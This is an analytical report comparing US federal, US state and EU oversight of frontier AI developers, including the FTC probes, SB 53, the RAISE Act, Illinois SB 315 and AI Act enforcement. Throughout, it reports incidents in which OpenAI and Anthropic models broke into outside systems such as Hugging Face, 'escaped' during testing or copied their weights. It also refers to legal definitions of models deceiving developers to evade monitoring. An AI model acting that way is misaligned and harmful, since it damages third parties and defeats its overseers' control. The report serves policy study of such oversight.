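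The FTC is already investigating AI companies under these powers. It took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, but the investigation became public only on 30 September. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, as an FTC spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

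Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, a source told Axios. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC also plans to compel top executives to testify. It plans to send demands to outside AI organisations as well, and AI Central names METR, which examined several of the incidents, as one target.

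*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that when the investigation became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. No charges or settlement appear to have followed. The demands of 14 October are the latest known step.

This oversight has been uneven so far. The investigation covers other AI companies too, but the first known demands went to two that had voluntarily disclosed serious incidents. The agency had good reason to start there, because it needs to know why those incidents happened. Still, other companies may conclude that disclosure makes a subpoena more likely, and outside evaluators may hesitate to examine an incident if they could be subpoenaed too. The Force's reporting rule gives companies a reason to disclose, but a company has little to fear from hiding an incident unless someone else is likely to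 discover it.

Ferguson helps lead the Force, which oversees the Accord, while his agency, the FTC, would decide whether breaking the Accord was deceptive. This could make enforcement quicker, because the FTC would hear about missed deadlines early, but it could also make enforcement more political. Trump has said he will "only encourage AI" and rely on law enforcement to "rein things in if we have to", so companies cannot be sure that the agency will treat the same breach the same way each time.

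### The two schemes against the four tests

| Test | Government testing | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Closed, state-of-the-art models whose developers agree to take part | Six companies, with no stated exemption for open models |
| Common standard | One classified benchmark and an unclear definition of covered models | The same four layers, with the details left open |
| Verification | Federal officials test the model | An auditor that the company hires |
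| Sanction | None in the order | None in the Accord, though the FTC might act on false claims |

The testing framework and the Accord cover different companies. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the Accord, but they could still submit a closed model for government testing. Nvidia has signed, but it is a leading American developer of open-weight models, which the testing framework does not cover. Neither scheme covers a Chinese developer that releases its weights.

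Government testing offers better verification because officials examine the model themselves and the developer does not pay them. It could also provide a better common standard. A serious weakness of company frameworks is that results depend on how each company chooses to test itself, and the NSA could avoid this by running one benchmark on every closed model. But only people with access to the classified results could confirm that the agency treats every company alike.

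The Accord covers more of what can go wrong inside a company, from training onwards, and includes biological and chemical threats. A board could eventually learn more from the Accord's audits than the government would from a 30-day test, provided the auditors get enough access. Yet six auditors using six methods could approve very different levels of protection. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method.

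Companies may feel less free to decline testing than the formal rules suggest. TechTarget questions how voluntary the testing will be for companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. The Fable shutdown also showed every American developer that the government has other ways to take a model off the market. This pressure may persuade companies to take part, but it is strongest on those that depend on the US government, whether or not their models are the most dangerous.

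### Flexible methods and optional duties

Supporters see the lack of detail as a strength. A White House spokeswoman called the executive order a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes the Accord as in many ways a positive step, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

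The National Law Review analysis makes this case most persuasively. AI companies know things about their systems that regulators do not, and rules that prescribe each technical safeguard could soon be out of date. A duty to have effective controls and allow independent testing of them should last longer. The Accord also had the advantage of speed, since its signatories agreed to specific deadlines about nine weeks after signing it, and legislation would probably have taken much longer.

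Critics reply that nothing compels companies to take part or keep their commitments. The Congressional Research Service warns that the testing scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to participate, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Under the Accord, a company could miss every deadline and face no penalty for that alone.

The defence of flexibility doesn't answer this objection. A law could require every developer of a highly capable model to hire an independent auditor while leaving the auditor free to choose its methods. Public companies must already have their accounts audited but can run their businesses as they like. The benefits of flexibility come from leaving the methods open, so they would remain if participation became compulsory.

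Amending the framework would not be enough to make participation compulsory, because the order's testing section gives agencies no authority to license models. Congress is considering a bill that contains many of the Accord's principles, and the signatories have accepted that codification may make sense. AI Central suspects that they would welcome it because it would make their own practices the legal standard, and smaller competitors would find the cost of meeting that standard harder to bear. This possible burden is a good reason to base the duties on a model's capabilities, but it does little to justify leaving them optional for the companies with the most dangerous models.

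## State laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This is enforced self-regulation, in which the company writes the rules but the state can punish it for breaking them. Unlike the two federal schemes, these laws carry fines and apply to companies that never volunteered.

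California enacted the first of these laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois later adopted most of its definitions.

### Who SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

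Counting affiliates' revenue stops a wealthy group from avoiding the law by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary. But a start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, spend it on a training run and still not count as large, because investment isn't revenue. A distilled model could also fall below the compute threshold, since the law doesn't mention the computation used to train its teacher model.

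The legislature expected some of these gaps, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need another law. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider how easily outsiders can check who is covered. Checking is difficult because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used.

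### What a covered company has to do

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects. These include how the company sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. It can make a material change at any time but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

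The law adds several other duties:

- Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model when it releases it. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.
- A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
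- Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

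SB 53 also protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. Other staff do not get these protections but are still covered by California's general whistleblower law.

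These employee reports matter because SB 53 doesn't create a team of inspectors. The state depends heavily on what companies publish and report, and on what their staff disclose.

Employees can sue over breaches of the whistleblower protections, but only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalty. The penalty depends on how serious the violation was, up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but they face no fine under that clause if they fail to.

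### Why a vague framework is easier to obey

SB 53 specifies which subjects a framework must cover, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. No official has to approve the framework before the company starts using it.

Suppose one company promises not to release a model if testers get useful help with a biological weapon in more than 1% of attempts, and another promises to "apply appropriate mitigations where warranted". Both then release models that give such help in 5% of attempts. The first company has clearly broken its framework and could be fined. The second could say it considered its mitigations appropriate, and the attorney general would struggle to prove otherwise.

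SB 53 creates more legal risk for a company that makes a specific, useful promise than for one that makes a vague promise. A lawyer advising the first company would suggest writing more like the second. Frameworks were already vague before the law took effect, so it can't be the main cause, but it gives companies another reason to keep them vague.

SB 53 also does little to stop a company from withdrawing a strict promise. To make a retreat like Anthropic's from its unconditional pledge in February 2026, a company whose framework is covered by the law only has to publish the change and justify it.

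Companies may also try to limit their legal risk by splitting their promises between documents. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep compliance documents separate from their main frameworks. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under SB 53, a company can promise more in its main framework without risking a fine for falling short. A court might not accept this separation, because the law broadly defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements could also apply to either document.

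SB 53 does standardise the harm that companies must address. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading human control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a framework limited to harm on that scale would leave out much of what the law covers.

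The definition also avoids a problem with the industry's jailbreak scales. Under SB 53, information doesn't contribute to catastrophic risk if the public can already get it in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A company can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that information is already available. As a result, one developer's weak safeguards don't reduce what the law requires of other developers, at least for dangerous information.

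### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

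OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It considers the extra safeguards necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report it published with the model.

No ruling, fine or settlement over the complaint appears to be public. OpenAI may well have intended the meaning it now gives the rule, since a model that hacks well but can't act for long without supervision is less likely to cause trouble on its own. But SB 53 doesn't say whose interpretation counts when a framework is unclear. OpenAI wrote the rule, decided whether the model met its conditions, and explained what the rule meant when it released the model. If the framework had plainly required the safeguards for every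 model with high cyber risk, OpenAI's defence would have been much weaker.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened safeguards across its research systems (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

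Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The newspaper describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. No court has yet decided whether the claims are justified.

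Those are general legal claims, and the attack shows why a prosecutor might prefer them to SB 53's incident rules. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody has reported any of these from the Hugging Face attack. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI could have argued that even this attack didn't qualify.

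Bonta could instead have tried to show that OpenAI had violated its own framework's rules on internal use, but that case would have depended on how specific those rules were. General consumer protection and nuisance law doesn't have this weakness, and it also applies to companies below SB 53's thresholds. But under it, a developer can't easily tell in advance what precautions will satisfy a court.

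### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a heavily amended final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The table compares the three laws using the text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

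| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Framework | Must describe the company's approach | Must describe it "in detail" | Must describe the company's approach, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
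| Outside check | Company says how far it used outside evaluators | Same | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year, from 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The laws are similar partly because New York weakened its own. The earlier version allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also defined large developers by compute, while the final version uses California's revenue threshold. The amendments made the rules more consistent between states but reduced the penalties for breaking them.

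New York could do more than California about vague frameworks. Its law requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", which gives the attorney general a basis for challenging a framework that contains almost none. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations to implement the law, and could use them to explain how much detail is enough. The office can also consider requiring companies to report or publish more. These powers don't clearly let it set one capability threshold for every company, but they could make the companies' different thresholds easier to compare.

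A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contact people, so the requirement isn't a safety licence. It gives the state a public list of the companies it considers covered, so outsiders could notice if a developer were missing.

New York's law is weaker for employees, as it contains no whistleblower protections of its own. Illinois gives safety staff protections much like California's.

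### What an Illinois auditor can check

Illinois adds the most, because it requires an outside auditor to check the developer's compliance every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

The auditor is entitled to all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. That is far more than the Future of Life Institute or FAR.AI can see. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. Some secrecy makes sense because a stolen report could help an attacker, but a strict ban on notes could make a complicated audit difficult.

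In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for access, though the developer may still redact trade secrets and other sensitive information.

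These audits should make verification much more even, because every large developer will face the same kind of review with similar access to documents. They would also make it harder to leave disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex unresolved, since the auditor would have to decide what an unclear rule required. But Illinois requires the auditor to check whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework is strict enough, so two companies with very different capability thresholds could both get a clean report.

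Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a consistent set of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) goes further, calling the result "essentially a national framework". But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws.

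The first description fits better for now. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, and it could use much the same framework in all three states. A patchwork could develop later, because California may change its definitions after the yearly reviews, New York can issue regulations, and other states may write their own laws. If one state lowered its compute threshold and the others didn't, some developers would have duties in that state but not in the others.

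### California's rules for auditors

California doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, but two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 will regulate AI auditors. SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", auditors whose expertise in AI risks the state has formally recognised. By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for recognising them. According to the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider their technical expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending auditors, taking account of failings such as misleading reports.

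The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, anyone must register before selling or carrying out a covered audit in California. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the requirements, which include a ban on negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

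Neither law requires an audit. SB 813 explicitly makes audits voluntary, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer may therefore pay for an audit if it expects a good result and skip it otherwise. SB 813 offers a small incentive by making an audit relevant evidence if someone later sues over harm from the AI system, though a good audit doesn't settle the case.

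California's and Illinois's laws could be more useful in combination. Illinois will require audits from January 2028 but has no system for licensing auditors, while California plans to create such a system without requiring anyone to hire the auditors it licenses. If developers covered by Illinois's law chose auditors recognised by California, their reports would be easier to compare. The timing is awkward because Illinois's requirement begins on the date California's criteria for auditors are due, and California's register of auditors may come a year later.

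### Developers and weights outside the state

None of the three laws exempts a company for being foreign. California's SB 53 has no clause limiting it to models developed or used in the state. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Illinois's law uses similar wording for registration.

All three laws define deployment to include making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. This definition plainly covers a developer in Paris or Beijing that sells access to customers in New York. It probably also covers a developer that publishes its weights on a website in another country and lets New Yorkers download them, because it doesn't depend on where the file is stored.

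Enforcing the law would be much harder. A court could hear the case only if the developer had enough of a connection to the state. Paying customers in New York would help establish that connection, but a free download offered worldwide might not be enough. The state would also have to show that the model had crossed the compute threshold, using training records that could be on servers abroad. Even if the state won, it could have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no offices or money in the United States.

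The state could more easily find a local business that runs the downloaded model, but using the model wouldn't by itself subject that business to the framework duties. Those duties apply to large developers that trained a frontier model themselves. In New York, only large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement, even though the $1,000 daily fine for operating without one refers to "any person".

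State laws are easier to enforce against companies that have staff, customers and assets in the United States. A foreign developer may have the same legal duties as an American one, but it can ignore them at less risk if it does no business in the country.

### The federal effort to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade Congress to pass a federal law that overrides the states (preemption), or persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.

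It didn't deter the states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed New York's law soon afterwards. Illinois followed seven months later. By April the administration was promoting a comprehensive federal law to replace what it saw as a patchwork of state laws, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Bonta said in the autumn that he had opposed three federal attempts to block state AI regulation. None of the three frontier laws appears to have been overturned.

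The California and Illinois legislatures evidently accept part of the administration's argument, that one rule is better than dozens. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted from 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Bonta has also joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate large AI models, but he objects to Washington blocking state laws without putting adequate protections in their place.

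The effect of preemption on consistency depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress overrode them and passed nothing else, companies would again choose whether to have a framework, and the White House Accord covers only six of them. Companies would be treated uniformly only in that none would have a legal duty. Preemption would also cancel Illinois's audits before they began.

A federal law that imposed its own duties could apply more evenly than the state laws. Congress could set one deadline for incident reports, require the same audit everywhere and define a minimum that every framework must meet. It could also give federal officials stronger tools against foreign companies, such as limits on doing business with American customers. How strict the minimum was would matter as much as how widely it applied, because a weak federal rule that overrode stronger state ones would hold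 every company to the same low standard.

The states have left room for a federal replacement. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules also require comparable independent audits. The Accord probably wouldn't qualify in its present form, because it has little detail on how auditors should work and sets no deadline for reporting incidents.

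The scope of any federal preemption would also affect cases like California's lawsuit against OpenAI. A narrow law might displace only state rules written for frontier models, leaving attorneys general free to use nuisance and consumer protection law. A broad law could block those cases as well. OpenAI and its competitors would then answer mainly to federal agencies, and so far no federal law requires developers to keep the promises in their frameworks.

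## The European Union's code of practice

Congress has not passed a binding law on frontier models, but the European Union has. Its AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, with heavier duties for the most advanced models. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. A company that refuses to sign the code must still show by other means that it meets these duties, whereas a company that stays out of the White House Accord has no obligations under it.

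The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to punish breaches a year later. It enforces the duties in every member state through its AI Office, so companies face one regulator instead of 27.

### Which models carry the heavier duties

The heavier duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and there is no revenue test.

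Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's training computation before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, so notification may come months before the model is finished.

The developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The burden is on the developer to show, using evidence such as benchmark results or forecasts, that the model's capabilities will not match those of the most advanced models. The duties apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards such as filters do not affect whether a model counts as having systemic risk, but they count towards the duty to reduce that risk.

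If a developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model that scored well below the leading ones on every benchmark, it might win this argument. The Commission could reverse its decision if the facts changed or the developer had misled it.

The test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the threshold rises as the field advances. A model released in 2028 with the abilities of a 2026 flagship might not face the heavier duties, even if it could still give serious help with a weapon. This problem is worse in the industry's jailbreak scales.

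The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power could cover distilled models. California's law has no similar provision.

### What the safety chapter demands

A provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

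Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few with systemic-risk models, and most of its steps resemble those in company safety frameworks:

- The company writes a safety and security framework and keeps it up to date.
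- It identifies the systemic risks its model could pose and works out scenarios in which they would cause harm.
- It defines levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and applies safeguards.
- It has outside experts test highly capable models, with some exceptions.
- It reports to the AI Office on each model before release and monitors the model afterwards.

The chapter lets each company choose its own risk levels, provided it can justify them. Two signatories could therefore set different risk levels for biological weapons, as they can under SB 53. But a vague framework protects a company less than it does in California, because the underlying duty in the EU is to assess and reduce the risk. The AI Office can therefore tell a company that its framework was too weak, even if the company followed it faithfully.

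### What signing changes

Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the code creates no binding duties of its own. Signing mainly changes how a company shows that it complies with the AI Act. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code.

A company that does not sign has to report its own measures and explain why they are enough. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the code's, which makes the code a reference point even for companies that reject it. The Commission also warns that these companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

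Signing the code does not guarantee that the Commission will find a company compliant. The Commission's guidelines reserve the presumption of compliance for formal technical standards, although UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) describes signatories as benefiting from it. The standards should eventually replace the code. Until then, following the code is a convenient way to show compliance and may reduce a fine.

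### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission keeps an updated list of signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In September 2026 it contained 21 full signatories and one partial signatory, down from the 26 companies Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025. The table shows where the main developers stood in September.

| Position | Developers | How they show compliance |
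|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 15 others | By following the code |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | By following the code on safety and by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Not on the list | Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | By other means, for any covered model they supply in the EU |

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code, and it had not changed its position a year later, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Yet Meta later signed the White House Accord, while Amazon and Microsoft signed the European code but not the Accord. Whether a company volunteers evidently depends on the scheme, so a list of voluntary signatories is a poor way to decide which companies have to manage dangerous models.

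None of the leading Chinese developers has signed the code, but the Act applies to any company that supplies a model in the EU as a commercial activity, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU if its model poses systemic risk, which gives the AI Office someone to contact.

Signing the code does not show that a company has a framework. Mistral is a full signatory but had not published one by early June 2026. It may have given one to the AI Office privately, or it may not yet have had a model that required one. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

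### What refusal has cost so far

Meta has faced no visible penalty for refusing to sign. The Commission has not announced any fine or formal proceedings against it. The Commission may have sent Meta extra questions without the public knowing, since it rarely names the companies it contacts, but these would only have meant more paperwork.

Companies that refused to engage at all may have fared worse. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a set of requests about copyright and training data sent to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A signatory could meet those criteria, and a company that refused to sign the code could avoid meeting them by publishing the summary.

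OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies under the closest known scrutiny, both signed in full. The scrutiny is reasonable because it concerns incidents in which their models attacked outside organisations, and signing should not protect a company from questions about those. But it leaves Meta with little evidence that declining to sign put it at a disadvantage. The incentive to sign will remain weak unless the Commission examines non-signatories more closely, as it said it would.

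### Why the open-source exemption ends at systemic risk

The AI Act exempts providers of some open-source models from part of its rules. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on their models, and those based outside the EU don't need a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about the data.

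For a model to qualify, its provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A model does not qualify if its licence limits use to research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Charging for access also disqualifies the model, although the provider may sell optional support.

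The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, because it rests largely on transparency. Someone who can download a model and read about its design needs less documentation from its developer, but this transparency does not make the model less able to help with a cyberattack. The provider of a highly capable open model therefore has the same duties to assess and reduce risk as a closed competitor, even though fewer of its safeguards remain effective once the weights are released.

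This avoids the gap for open models in the White House's testing framework.

### From the first requests to a possible formal case

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

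A further regulation, summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August. It governs how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission picks independent experts to evaluate the model, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine. The US government had no comparable procedure when it acted against Claude Fable 5.

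The first requests for information went out in late August, probably on the 24th. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and as a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, he is more likely to be right than Mondaq, which gives 29 August. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen posted about the requests that weekend. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring one or giving misleading answers.

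Accounts also differ on how many companies received requests. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission gave that figure for all the requests together. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Virkkunen later spoke of about ten companies questioned on safety and about 20 on copyright. Those figures make the Commission's version more likely.

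The safety requests covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The Commission sent guidance on carrying out the outside tests, which could make results from different companies easier to compare. It also sent binding requests to several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), though it is not known how fully they answered. Neither of the American federal schemes has reached a Chinese developer.

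The Commission then concentrated on the summer's incidents:

- On 11 September a spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
- In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
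- On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected Europe and which models were involved.
- By early December it was planning formal proceedings against both, which could begin that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing their replies.

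The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer, restricted a model or announced an evaluation of its own under these powers.

Virkkunen explained the November questions in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law requires, she said, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, even honest companies will leave some incidents unreported, and companies that monitor their models badly will leave more.

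### Models that cause harm before release

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence, because the attacks happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the rules did not apply.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a different reading. According to the official, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest another route, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

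The Commission's case is stronger for models that a company later sells in Europe. Its 2025 guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, and they require risk assessment from then on. They also count some cyberattacks as serious incidents, along with cases where a model copies its own weights to outside systems. The Act is harder to apply to a model that a company never releases, because the Act's duties fall on those who place models on the market. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

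If testing is exempt, any developer could run its most dangerous system internally for a year with no duties under the Act, while a competitor that released a weaker system would have to meet them all. SB 53 is clearer on this point because it requires large developers to address the risks of internal use.

### Objections to the code

When Meta refused to sign, it argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code's text describes it as guidance that helps companies meet existing duties without adding to or extending them. Meta might reply that companies have to follow guidance in practice once regulators use it as their benchmark, and the gap analysis lends that reply some support.

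A company that finds the code badly designed can propose another method, but it still has to assess the risk. Meta may have good alternatives. The leading American developers had adopted many of the code's steps before it existed, so their extra work is probably mainly documentation and outside testing. The burden on smaller companies is a more serious concern, though the code gives them some relief.

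Other critics worry that companies had too much influence. Companies took part in the consultations, and signatories now have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. This gives OpenAI and Google a regular channel to the people who supervise them, which outside researchers lack. But independent experts wrote the text, and the Commission and a board of member states had to confirm that it was adequate. The members of the Frontier Model Forum wrote their jailbreak scale without such a check. If the code proves too lenient, the AI Office can still enforce the law behind it.

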